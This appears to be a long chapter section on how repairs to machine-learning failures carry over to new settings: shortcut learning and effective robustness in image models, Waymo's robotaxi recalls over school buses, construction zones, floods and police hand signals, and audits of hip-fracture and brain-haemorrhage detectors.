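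The 2024 survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* warns that most tests check only whether a model still uses a known shortcut. A model can pass such a test by switching to an unknown shortcut. *MiMu* (2025) tries to reduce transformers' reliance on several shortcuts at once, but does not settle how shortcuts affect one another.

### From artificial changes to natural ones

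Cities and hospitals differ in many ways at once, and few of those differences resemble added noise. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, which included both artificial changes and natural ones, such as photographs other people had collected differently. They found in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* that robustness to artificial changes often carried over little or not at all to natural ones.

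They also had to separate robustness from plain accuracy. A model that does better on familiar photographs usually does better on new ones too, even if nobody has tried to make it robust. Taori and colleagues plotted the two accuracies for 78 ordinary models and fitted a line. A model's *effective robustness* is its accuracy on the new data beyond what the line predicts:

$$\rho=\text{acc}_{\text{new}}-\beta(\text{acc}_{\text{old}})$$

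Here β is the prediction from the line. Suppose ordinary X-ray models with 75% accuracy at their own hospital have 63% accuracy at another, and those with 80% at home have 69% at the other. A repair raises a model's accuracy from 75% to 80% at home and from 63% to 70% at the other hospital. The line predicts a 6-point gain at the other hospital for any model that improves this much at home, and the repaired model gains 7, so the repair's effective robustness is 1 point.

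Effective robustness helps explain the gain, but it is a poor measure of whether a repair was worthwhile, because patients benefit from all 7 points. It can even be high for a bad model. On similar-looking frames from videos, adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, yet they were 8.5 points less accurate than comparable ordinary networks. Taori and colleagues call this difference in accuracy *relative robustness* and advise developers to look for an improvement in both measures.

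Training on larger and more varied data was the only approach that helped with several natural shifts, and it did not always work. A model trained on a billion Instagram images had an effective robustness of 1.5 points, while one trained on 300 million images collected by Google had −0.2.

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found a similar link between accuracy on the original data and accuracy on new data for satellite images and wildlife photographs. The link held across different network designs, amounts of training data and lengths of training. But it was weaker for Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals. A company that improves a tissue classifier at one hospital therefore has less reason to expect a matching improvement at another.

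### Large pretrained models

Foundation models are trained on far more varied images than the models of 2020 were, which has made them less fragile but has not stopped them from relying on shortcuts. Li and colleagues found that many ImageNet photographs of cardboard boxes carry a Chinese watermark. They added a similar watermark to every test photograph and measured how far accuracy fell.

| Network | Training images | Accuracy without watermark | Fall with watermark |
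|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 76.1% | 26.7 points |
| ViT-B/32 | ImageNet | 75.9% | 8.7 points |
| RegNet | ImageNet | 80.8% | 14.1 points |
| RegNet | A billion Instagram images, then ImageNet | 83.3% | 6.5 points |

More varied data seems to have helped in the two RegNet rows, since the watermark lowered accuracy by half as much while accuracy without it rose only slightly. Data is not the only factor, because ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32, in the first two rows, trained on the same photographs and were equally accurate without the watermark, but ResNet-50 lost three times as much accuracy with it.

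CLIP, a foundation model trained on web images and captions, lost 4 to 5 points. Its training data probably explains the loss, because Li and colleagues found the same watermarks on boxes in a public web collection used to train some versions of CLIP. Collecting more images from the same source can add more examples of the shortcut.

Alavi's 2026 results show that pretraining does not prevent the Whac-A-Mole effect either. On the bird photographs, removing one shortcut from CLIP changed accuracy in the same directions as before, whether Alavi retrained the whole network or only a classifier on top. Pretraining did reduce how much of the network needed retraining. With a pretrained ResNet-50, retraining only the last layer raised accuracy for the worst group to 95.7%, close to the 98.2% from retraining everything. With a network trained from scratch on the cats and dogs, the same repair reached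 only 19.0%, compared with 71.3% for full retraining. The pretrained network had apparently learned what the birds look like, but its final layer gave that information too little weight. Kina and Petersen drew a similar conclusion about chest drains.

### New cities and countries

In 2020, *Train in Germany, Test in the USA* tested detectors that locate cars in three dimensions on data from a different country than the one they were trained on, and their accuracy dropped drastically. The main cause was the difference in car size between the countries. Correcting for the average size in the new country recovered much of the loss.

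That result supports diagnosing failures over collecting data in bulk, since one correction helped with cars of every kind. But it also shows why a repair may work only in one place. Developers had to know the average size of cars in the new country, and a detector corrected for American cars would need another correction elsewhere.

More recent evidence on whole driving models is more limited. *Autonomous Driving Research Requires a Community-Driven Data Paradigm* (Yoo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested Alpamayo 1.5, a model that plans a car's path from its sensor data, on scenes from Northern Europe and India without further training. The European scenes came from a dataset recorded in bad weather. The model misread traffic lights, misjudged which road users mattered most and handled unpredictable behaviour poorly. SAM 3, a general model for outlining objects, missed some emergency vehicles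 that look different from those in the standard datasets.

The qualitative probe shows selected failures, with no failure rate and no comparison with familiar roads, where the model may make some of the same mistakes. Yoo and colleagues were also arguing for wider use of neglected datasets, which gave them a reason to look for failures. The location may not have caused the failures, because other countries' datasets often come from different cameras in different positions. Yoo and colleagues cite earlier work in which even small changes in sensor placement considerably reduced performance.

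A better experiment would be to repair a model in one city and measure the targeted failure in several others, with the same sensors on every car. Yoo and colleagues counted 647 papers since 2012 that introduced real-world driving datasets, from nearly 50 countries, but most research uses three datasets from a few cities in the United States, Germany and Singapore. A repair that works on all three could still depend on something those cities have in common.

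Self-driving car companies act as though improvements made in one city only partly carry over to others. Yoo and colleagues write that the industry expands city by city, collecting data, adapting its models and checking safety before each launch. They note that Waymo served 11 American metropolitan areas in May 2026. Launching this way is weak evidence about how well the models transfer, because a careful company would test in each new city even if it expected its software to work there.

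### New hospitals

Medical images often contain traces of the hospital they came from that are unrelated to disease. Li and colleagues cite a study in which models for diagnosing COVID-19 did much worse once researchers removed cues such as hospital tags from the X-rays. A model that has learned which hospitals have the sickest patients can appear accurate on data from those hospitals but fail at a hospital whose tag was not in its training data.

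Repairs can depend on local conditions too. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang and colleagues, 2024) covers models for images of skin, eyes and chests, including six chest X-ray datasets from around the world. The models used patients' demographic traits as shortcuts. Correcting for this narrowed the gaps between groups on data like the training data, but the models that were fairest on that data were often no longer the fairest on data from elsewhere.

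For example, suppose one hospital takes most older patients' X-rays at the bedside, and the poorer images lower the model's scores for them by 0.1. Developers add 0.1 to every older patient's score, and the model now misses the same share of disease in old and young. At a second hospital, where older patients stand for their X-rays like everyone else, the extra 0.1 only causes false alarms, because the developers corrected for age when the cause was the bedside X-ray.

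Yang and colleagues also found that models with less demographic information in their features were often the fairest in new settings. This seems to conflict with Gupta and colleagues' finding that the layers of Rad-DINO with the least information about race had the largest gaps. But Gupta and colleagues compared layers within one frozen network, and early layers may also lack information about disease. Yang and colleagues compared separately trained models, so their result is more useful for choosing a model for a hospital than for predicting what would happen if someone deleted the information from an existing one.

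These results concern gaps between groups, and a model can become less fair at a new hospital while remaining accurate on average. Evidence on accuracy is somewhat more encouraging. Ktena and colleagues added generated images to their training data, and these helped most on data from outside the training distribution. However, the images added general variety rather than repairing one diagnosed failure.

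### Shared causes, varied data or a better model

When a repaired model also does better on other failures, the first explanation to rule out is that the model has improved in general, since accuracy on the original test accounts for much of the progress on new tests of natural photographs. General improvement is especially easy to mistake for a repair when the test consists of an earlier model's failures. Taori and colleagues included such a test, ImageNet-A, which contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ordinary photographs did hardly better than guessing on it, while more accurate models improved steeply, with or without special training for robustness. A company that replaces its detector and tests the new one on the old one's mistakes will probably see a similar jump.

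Similarity to the training images is a good explanation for why the noise patches and AugMix did equally well on ImageNet-C but so differently on dissimilar corruptions, which general improvement cannot explain. It also fits the results from the driving simulator, where training against one kind of traffic attack reduced crashes from others that probably exploited the same weaknesses. Alavi's results fit too, since the eight shortcuts were unrelated and removing four did not help with the other four.

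Varied data helps partly for the same reason, since a more varied collection is more likely to contain something that resembles the next failure. This would also explain why its results have been uneven. Even a billion images help little if none of them show how the new city or hospital differs, and they can do harm if they repeat the shortcut the model already learned.

The best-supported explanation is therefore that a repair carries over to failures with the same cause, but most of the evidence comes from altered photographs and simulated traffic. A hospital group could test this on patients by training several ordinary models and plotting each one's performance at the home hospital against its performance at others, then fitting a line. If the repaired model lies above the line for untreated collapsed lungs at the other hospitals, but not for equally rare diseases, the developers probably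 fixed a cause that those hospitals share. If it moves along the line for every condition, they have built a better model, which is good for patients but gives no reason to think they identified the cause correctly.

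## Repairs and recurrences in deployed robotaxis

When Waymo recalls its robotaxis, it has to tell the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) what went wrong, what it changed and when. Outsiders can then check whether the failure recurred, which they can rarely do with a company's own account of its data engine. Waymo owns the cars, so it can carry out these recalls remotely by sending new software or barring the cars from certain roads. Between December 2025 and November 2026, it filed recalls over school buses, flooded roads, freeway construction zones, closed freeway lanes and police hand signals. Its cars kept passing school buses and entering closed freeway lanes after it had released a fix for each problem.

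### A rule about blocking buses

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, a sign that swings out from the side of the bus. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta approached such a bus from a side street. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped at first, then drove across the front of the bus, near children getting off, and down the other side past the stop arm. NHTSA learned of the event from a media report and opened an investigation in October.

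Waymo gave its explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the form on which a manufacturer describes a defect. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. The failure had four steps:

1. The car stopped, or began to stop, for the school bus.
2. Its software predicted what the vehicles around it were about to do.
3. From these predictions, it calculated that the car might be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle.
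4. A rule about keeping out of the way of priority vehicles then made the car drive on, although the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

The rule existed before the problem, which Waymo says appeared only with a software release dated 20 August 2025 that changed the prediction method. This is a rule conflict like the one that leaves a car stuck behind a parked ambulance, except that here the cars followed the wrong rule. They had already begun to stop for the buses, so more pictures of school buses would probably not have helped. The failure also shows why developers need regression tests for the whole system, since a change to prediction made an unchanged driving rule fail.

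Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. The company began installing a fix on 5 November and finished on 17 November, eight weeks after the first event it traced to the fault. The fleet drove roughly 16 million miles in those eight weeks, based on NHTSA's figure of about 2 million miles a week. In the new software, the rule about blocking other vehicles no longer overrides the requirement to wait for the bus.

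The faulty prediction method may not explain every incident. Waymo linked it to 12 citations, all for events between 25 September and 14 November, but school districts had recorded about twice as many illegal passes. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from an NHTSA official to Waymo, mentions 19 in Austin, and *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2025) reports six in Atlanta since May. Some of the difference is probably because not every illegal pass leads to a citation. But if the first Atlanta case was in May, it came before the August release and must have had another cause.

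### Violations after the fix

Waymo told the Austin school district on 5 November that the updates were in place. The district counted five more violations by 20 November, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. These violations are weak evidence that the fix failed, because some cars ran the old software until 17 November. Later violations are stronger evidence. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) quotes a district spokesperson who said that Waymo had received its 20th citation by 1 December. The spokesperson also said that Waymo refused the district's request to keep its cars off the road during school pick-up and drop-off hours.

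In early December, the district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven school buses from different manufacturers. Waymo brought two cars and tested them for four hours. The district's transport director, Kris Hafezizadeh, told School Transportation News that another two or three violations followed. By mid-January, the total was 24.

A rough calculation suggests that the November fix made little immediate difference in Austin. If the school year began in mid-August, the first 19 violations occurred over about 13 weeks, or 1.5 a week. The next five occurred over about five school weeks, excluding holidays, compared with about seven expected at the earlier rate. Even with no improvement, chance would produce five or fewer in more than a quarter of such periods. The calculation assumes that the cars met buses equally often before and after the fix.

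### The wrong answer on 12 January

One of the January violations had a different cause, at least in its last step. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate vehicles, reconstructed it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo was travelling in clear daylight towards a school bus that had stopped to pick up children on a wide street in Austin. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then drove past the bus, and the Waymo sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed before an assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the extended stop arms, followed by one more car.

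The January incident involved a different failure from the recalled defect, although in both cases a bystander would have seen the car stop for the bus and then leave too early. In the recalled defect, the software overrode a correct stop by itself. In January, the car stopped and sent an appropriate query to a person, who answered it incorrectly. Waymo could have fully repaired the priority rule and this would still have happened. The NTSB's preliminary account does not yet name a probable cause or explain why the car needed to query a person about a bus with flashing lights in clear daylight, which may be a perception problem.

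How much a car should trust a "No" depends on what it has already detected. Suppose its software is 90% sure that the bus has active signals, and assistants get 2% of such questions wrong (both numbers are invented). If the software and the assistants make errors independently, the chance that the signals are active after a "No" is

$$\frac{0.9\times0.02}{0.9\times0.02+0.1\times0.98}\approx 16\%$$

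A car that always follows the answer would then pass an active school bus in about one of every six such cases. If a second assistant, who had not seen the first answer, also said "No", the chance would fall to about 0.4%. Waiting for the second answer takes a little time, while a wrong decision to go could injure a child. The weights in the formal definition of a corner case are meant to capture this same asymmetry.

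### What the counts can show

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a *recall query* (an investigation of whether a recall fixed the defect) covering 2,895 vehicles. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the remedy. NHTSA will also look for the causes of the later incidents. This matters because the January event shows that these causes can differ from the original one.

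Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. Luck is unlikely to explain the lack of citations, because Austin had recorded 24 violations in about 18 school weeks, a pace that would have produced more than 25 in the roughly 20 school weeks between the end of March and early November. Something must have changed, but it could be the cars' behaviour, how often they met school buses, or how often authorities issued citations. Citations also undercount failures. For example, there was no citation for the first event that Waymo traced to the faulty prediction method, in which a car slowed to 5 mph and then drove on.

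Estimating a failure rate also requires the number of times the cars met a stopped school bus. In January, Education Week (2026) quoted Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, saying that the cars safely handled "thousands of school bus encounters weekly". If that means 3,000, the cars had about 60,000 encounters in those 20 school weeks. By the rule of three, the failure rate would then be below one in 20,000, assuming every failure led to a citation. Outsiders could compare failure rates without these guesses if Waymo published the actual number of encounters before and after each software change.

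Comparing Waymo's cars with human drivers also requires knowing how often each meets a stopped school bus. Peña said in KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) that the November updates had made the cars better than human drivers around school buses. Cameras on Austin's school buses record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year by all drivers. About half of those, or 3,500, would fall between mid-August and mid-January, when Waymo had 24, or 0.7%. Waymo's cars therefore did better than the average Austin driver only if they made up more than 0.7% of the vehicles that met stopped buses. On 12 January, five of the six vehicles that passed the bus had human drivers, but one street on one morning is too small a sample for a comparison.

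### Freeway construction zones

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025. The following spring, its cars entered closed or partly closed construction zones 13 times, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). They entered such zones 11 more times in the autumn, according to reports of the later recall.

| When and where | Entries | What went wrong, according to Waymo | Waymo's response |
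|---|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April, Phoenix | 6 | Cars did not recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them | Restricted freeway driving, then improved how it detects and responds to closures |
| 18 May, San Francisco Bay Area | 7 | Cars drove between cones because they gave priority to avoiding other hazards, did not recognise the zone, or both | Restricted freeway driving, then updated the software in June |
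| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Cars entered closed lanes in unusual circumstances | Withdrew from freeways and began work on a remedy |
| 9 November | 3 | The same | The same |

The first repair was narrow. The Phoenix closures were planned in advance, so Waymo could reduce the risk by tracking them better. Better tracking doesn't help a car that has recognised the cones but drives between them to avoid something else. A month after cars entered the Phoenix closures, cars in the Bay Area failed in a partly different way.

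The June remedy was much broader. Waymo improved the recognition of construction zones and gave them higher priority against other hazards. It also made the cars slow down when they detect that they may be in one, which reduces the danger even if they have misread the scene. Waymo gave remote assistants more ways to help a car that had already entered a zone. It began returning to freeways on 25 June.

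The failure still recurred. Citing the new recall, Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that three cars entered a closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, in the autumn. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates this to 5 November, although the recall puts three entries on 9 November. In a separate incident on another freeway, a Waymo tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic, and briefly drove on the shoulder.

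California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. Its spokesperson told KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) that the latest events had come after restrictions and corrective actions that followed the May entries. Waymo then suspended driverless freeway trips in other states as well. On 19 November, it filed the new recall for closed freeway lanes, which covers 4,488 vehicles. (A lower figure of 3,871, repeated in The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, matches the June recall and may have been copied from it.)

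The June repair may have worked on the cases it was designed for, despite the autumn recall. In the Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, Waymo attributes the problem to unusual circumstances, which is too vague to compare with the causes in May. The recall's count of entries starts on 1 October, 14 weeks after the cars returned to freeways. If there were no entries in those weeks, something may have changed in the autumn, such as the software or where the cars drove. For instance, Waymo added freeway service in Austin in September. If the recall leaves out earlier entries, the June repair may never have worked well.

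The totals can't settle this either, because the rate depends on how far the cars drove. There were 13 entries in 38 days in the spring and 11 in 40 days in the autumn. If Waymo's cars drove, say, 1 million freeway miles in the first period and 3 million in the second, the rate fell from 13 per million miles to under 4. If they drove the same distance in both, the rate fell only slightly.

The entries are also not independent. The 13 spring entries happened on only three days, five of them on one day and seven on another. Waymo's cars run the same software, so if one misreads a row of cones, others that reach it may make the same mistake. The rule of three assumes independent events, so a company would overstate its evidence by counting seven cars that correctly avoided one closure as seven separate successes. The number of different construction layouts matters more than the number of cars.

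### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Waymo reports in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. Because the car had detected the hazard, the failure was mainly in its response. More reliable detection would not have stopped the car without a change to that response.

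Waymo responded the same day by narrowing the operating domain, using weather controls and map changes to keep the cars away when and where faster roads were more likely to flood. The recall covers 3,791 vehicles. Waymo described these changes as an interim remedy and was still developing a final one. In its reply, NHTSA (2026) required Waymo to amend its recall report to describe the final remedy.

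The restriction did not end the problem. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets. The streets may have been slower ones that the April restriction did not cover, or the weather controls may have failed to predict the floods. Either way, the restriction protected the cars only where Waymo had correctly judged the risk in advance. A flash flood or a blocked drain can put deep water on a road that seemed safe an hour before, so the car itself still needs to stop when it meets water.

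### An officer hidden from view

The other recall of 19 November concerns intersections where a police officer directs traffic by hand. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) describes a crash on 8 May 2026. A Waymo stopped when an officer signalled it to, but passing traffic then briefly hid the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

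This crash resembles the school-bus failure, since both cars obeyed an order to stop and then moved before anyone had withdrawn it. A school-bus fix that made the software treat such orders as in force until someone cancelled them might have prevented this crash too. The November 2025 repair only changed which of two rules took priority near a school bus, so it would not necessarily cover the May crash, which seems to have occurred because the car stopped taking account of an officer it could no longer see.

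Waymo began sending out an update for hand signals in mid-September and completed it on 6 November, about six months after the crash, compared with eight weeks for the school-bus fix. Changing the priority between two existing rules may be easier than making a car remember an instruction. It is too early to know whether the hand-signal update has worked.

### Comparing the kinds of repair

Waymo has changed its driving software, tested its cars around more school buses, restricted where they drive and relied on people to answer the software's queries.

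| Kind of repair | Example | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Changed logic | Waiting for a school bus takes priority over clearing its way | More violations that winter, but no citations since March 2026, according to Waymo |
| New data | The session with seven school buses | Two or three more violations, then the same period without citations |
| Narrower operating domain | Restrictions where floods were likely | A wider pause in May after cars entered flooded streets |
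| Human help | A remote assistant identifies a school bus | A wrong answer sent the car past the bus on 12 January |

Changing the logic has the clearest advantage when engineers know the cause of a fault. Every car gets the same update, so a correct repair to the school-bus rule should work in both Atlanta and Austin without new examples from either city. But shared updates can also spread faults, as the August release did across the whole driverless fleet.

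The case for new data is the hardest to judge. School Transportation News describes the parking-lot session as a test, and any recordings that Waymo used for training would have taken time to reach the cars. The violations soon afterwards are therefore weak evidence about the value of the data. The later run without citations is also weak evidence, because Waymo may have made other changes in the meantime. A fair test would compare two versions of the software that differed only in whether they were trained on those recordings, as in the retraining experiments with random controls.

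Keeping cars off freeways prevents them from entering closed freeway lanes, but passengers lose freeway rides and the underlying weakness remains. Waymo is continuing freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel, so it can gather data and try repairs while a person is able to take over.

The June freeway remedy combined several kinds of repair. This is sensible when people are working on the road, because any one measure may fail. But when cars entered closed lanes again in the autumn, outsiders could not tell whether the recognition, the priorities or the human help had been inadequate.

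### Remote assistance when many cars need it

A remote assistant can handle a situation that no engineer foresaw, but one person can answer only a limited number of questions at once. A power cut turns off many traffic lights together, so cars all over a city can encounter the same problem within minutes. The San Francisco power cut of December 2025 tested this limit, and CBS News lists robotaxis that shut down during it among Waymo's difficulties in the city.

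Demand for remote assistance can grow quickly during a power outage, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 1,000 cars each request help once every two hours, and each request takes 30 seconds to answer. That makes 500 requests an hour, enough to keep about four assistants busy. Now suppose a power outage disables the traffic lights, and each car reaches ten dark intersections an hour and requests help at every one. Answering the resulting 10,000 requests an hour would take about 83 assistants. If only 20 are on duty, they can answer 2,400 an hour, fewer than one in four. The other cars wait, and those stopped in traffic can block other vehicles, including other robotaxis.

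Keeping 83 assistants ready for a rare event would leave most of them with nothing to do on an ordinary day. A company would do better to let its cars treat a dark traffic light as an all-way stop and ask an assistant only when something else is unclear. If that reduced the questions from ten an hour to one, about eight assistants could handle them.

The same reasoning applies to any edge case that affects many cars at once, such as a flood or a large street event. CBS News also mentions disruption during San Francisco's Fourth of July fireworks. Remote assistants work well for the many rare events that affect one car at a time, but less well when a rare event affects the whole fleet. Pressure to clear a backlog could also make errors like the one on 12 January more common.

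### A good average with recurring failures

Waymo's overall crash record is much better than these cases might suggest. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports the company's claim that its cars have 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer with pedestrian injuries than human drivers in the same cities. By September 2026, according to Rivers, Waymo was claiming 95% fewer serious crashes. Waymo made these comparisons itself and has an obvious interest in them, but NPR adds that independent analyses by the technology site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support the claim that the cars are safer than human drivers.

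The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* shows why such comparisons use rates. Accidents involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company put more cars on the road, but the newspaper's analysis of federal data found that crashes per million miles were falling. Anyone counting only accidents would have concluded that the cars were becoming more dangerous.

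Waymo's cars can have a low crash rate and still repeatedly pass school buses illegally, because very few of these violations end in a crash. Suppose that, over a certain distance, human drivers would have 20 serious-injury crashes and Waymo's cars have two. Suppose the cars also illegally pass 30 school buses over that distance, and each pass has a 1 in 1,000 chance of seriously injuring a child. The passes would add only 0.03 expected crashes to the two. Preventing them all would barely change the crash rate, but it would remove a danger that parents and regulators rightly take seriously.

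The average is also a poor guide to conditions that make up a small part of the driving. Suppose Waymo's cars have 91% fewer serious crashes per mile than human drivers on surface streets. Then 5% of their miles move to freeways, where their serious crash rate is three times as high. If the human benchmark stays the same, the overall reduction falls only from 91% to 90%. A city that allowed freeway driving because of that average would be relying mostly on evidence from other roads.

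Even a single crash can be hard to interpret. In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The injuries were minor, so statistics limited to serious injuries would exclude the crash. In a statement quoted by Education Week, Waymo argued that the car's lower speed at impact demonstrated its safety benefit. NHTSA is investigating whether the car was cautious enough given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. The car could have braked faster than a person would and still have approached too fast.

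These limits apply to other operators too, but most of the evidence is about Waymo because it has by far the largest presence. The Los Angeles Times reports that NHTSA opened an investigation of Tesla's Cybercab a day after its launch in Austin. That investigation is too recent to show whether a repair lasts.

Regulators also learn different things from averages and individual failures. California has let Waymo keep driving on surface streets, where it provides more than half a million trips a week. To return to the freeways, Waymo has to show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, even if its overall crash rate falls.

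## Failures and repairs in deployed diagnostic systems

Waymo can correct a fault by sending new software to every car, but a hospital usually can't fix a fault in a diagnostic model because only the manufacturer can change the model. The hospital can still choose which patients' scans go through the model and who checks the results, but to choose well, staff need to know which cases the model gets wrong.

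### The medical algorithmic audit

*Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design* (Oakden-Rayner, 2021) describes the *medical algorithmic audit*, a five-step procedure for finding a model's worst mistakes rather than measuring its average performance. Either the model's developer or the hospital can carry it out. Oakden-Rayner developed the audit with Xiaoxuan Liu and other colleagues, and the team tried it on a model that detects hip fractures on X-rays before any hospital used the model on patients.

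1. *Scoping.* The auditors write down what the model is for and what good it should do. The hip model is meant to find fractures in emergency patients, so that they reach the operating theatre sooner and fewer of them need further scans.
2. *Mapping.* They trace the patient's path through the hospital, list what could go wrong along the way and rank the risks.
3. *Collecting evidence.* They gather test data, earlier results, the model itself and a description of how the developers chose and labelled the training data.
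4. *Testing.* An expert looks through all the known errors for patterns. The auditors also compare subgroups of patients and, if they can, alter images on purpose to provoke errors.
5. *Reflection.* They decide what to do. A developer can retrain the model, change the score at which it raises an alarm, or narrow its intended use. A hospital can add human checks, stop using the model for some patients, or withdraw it altogether.

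To rank the risks, auditors score each one for severity, frequency and how easily staff would notice it in time. The hip team used scales from 1 to 4. Suppose a missed fracture scores 4 for severity and 2 for frequency, while a false alarm scores 2 and 3. Multiplying the scores gives 8 for the missed fracture and 6 for the false alarm, so the auditors look into missed fractures first. These numbers rank the risks but do not measure how safe the model is. The hip team left out the third score because staff would have had trouble noticing most of the errors, which is worrying.

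### What the audit of the hip-fracture model found

The model performed very well on standard measures. On 400 hips from the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia, half of them fractured, it had an AUC of 0.994, compared with 0.969 for five radiologists. It found 95.5% of the fractures and gave one false alarm, for a total of ten errors (2.5%).

The subgroups the auditors had chosen in advance, by age, sex and type of fracture, showed nothing alarming. The model did worse than the radiologists only on subtle fractures (AUC 0.964 against 0.982), and there were just nine of those. The expert's review of the errors found that several of the misread hips had bones or joints that already looked abnormal, because of Paget's disease (which disturbs the structure of bone) or a badly deformed femoral head. The auditors then searched the whole set for such hips and found six. The model had got three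 of them wrong, including its only false alarm.

The observed error rate of 50% comes from three errors in six cases, which are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 88%. The auditors also noticed this group because it contained errors, which makes a high observed rate more likely. Oakden-Rayner treats the result as a lead to investigate. The advice was to monitor false alarms in patients with deformed hips and, if the problem proved real, to exclude those patients from the model's intended use. The model already excluded hips with metal implants.

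Excluding patients is quick, but it works only if staff can recognise them before the model analyses the X-ray. It also denies those patients any benefit from the model, which the audit's designers warn could create a two-tier health service.

In another error, the model missed a fracture that a doctor would be unlikely to overlook, because the bone had moved far out of place. Maps of the image regions that most influenced the model suggested that it relied on the smooth inner curve of the hip, and in this patient the broken pieces formed a similar curve. That explanation is a guess based on one case, but it suggests images the developers could look for next.

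The model's most serious failure came on 81 hips from Stanford University Hospital in California, where it missed ten of 40 fractures at the threshold chosen in Adelaide. Its AUC was still 0.98. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so if every score is lower at the second hospital, AUC can stay the same while more fractures fall below the threshold.

Lowering the threshold from 0.62 to 0.0001 brought the share of fractures found back up to 97.4%, with five false alarms among the 41 healthy hips. The team chose the new threshold after seeing these results, so it would probably do a little worse on new patients. The repair is local, since the next hospital might need a different threshold. The team had no good explanation for the shift, and without one nobody can predict which hospitals will have the same problem.

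Setting a new threshold at least requires fairly little data. About 14% of the emergency hip images in Adelaide showed a fracture, so a similar hospital would need roughly 700 images to collect 100 fractures. If the model found 95 of those, its true sensitivity would probably lie between 89% and 98%. Collecting 100 abnormal hips would take far longer, because the auditors found only six among 400.

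### Brain haemorrhage detectors in ordinary use

Software that detects bleeding in the brain has been in clinical use for longer. In *Diagnostic Accuracy and Failure Mode Analysis of a Deep Learning Algorithm* (2021), Voter and colleagues examined an Aidoc product, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had already cleared for sale, on 3,605 head scans. According to *Deep learning in neurosurgery*, a 2025 review, the software found a smaller share of haemorrhages than the researchers expected from earlier studies, and more of its alarms were false. Accuracy was lower still in patients who had already had brain surgery, and it varied with the type and number of haemorrhages.

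Brain surgery changes normal anatomy, much as Paget's disease changes a hip, so both models may have trouble with anatomy that is unusual for reasons unrelated to the condition each is meant to detect. Excluding these patients is less attractive here than in the hip study, because doctors often scan people after brain surgery to check for bleeding.

Software that detects intracranial haemorrhages has performed well on average. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Machine and Deep Learning Methods in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection*, a 2026 review, combined 51 studies and found an average sensitivity of 94.5% and specificity (the share of patients without a haemorrhage who were correctly cleared) of 95.3%. The share of alarms that are false depends on how common haemorrhages are. In a recent set of 2,960 head scans from Würzburg, Germany, about 311 (10.5%) showed a haemorrhage. Software with the average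 performance would find 294 of these and miss 17. It would also raise about 125 false alarms, so three alarms in ten would be false. In a test set where half of the scans showed bleeding, only one alarm in 20 would be false.

The Würzburg scans come from *Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm for the detection of intracranial haemorrhages* (Tombach, Krompaß and colleagues, 2026). The team ran the first and revised versions of a detector on the same patients. Testing each version at a different hospital would have mixed up the effect of the update with differences between the patients.

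### When the software declines to answer

Tombach and colleagues also examined whether the detector's confidence score could serve as a threshold in clinical use. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that software reads 1,000 scans and makes 46 errors, six of which are missed haemorrhages. The hospital has it abstain on the 100 scans with the lowest confidence scores, which include 34 of the errors. Coverage falls to 90%, and the error rate on the remaining scans falls from 4.6% to 1.3%. But if two of the missed haemorrhages are among the remaining scans, the software has missed them with high confidence, and staff may be less inclined to recheck those scans.

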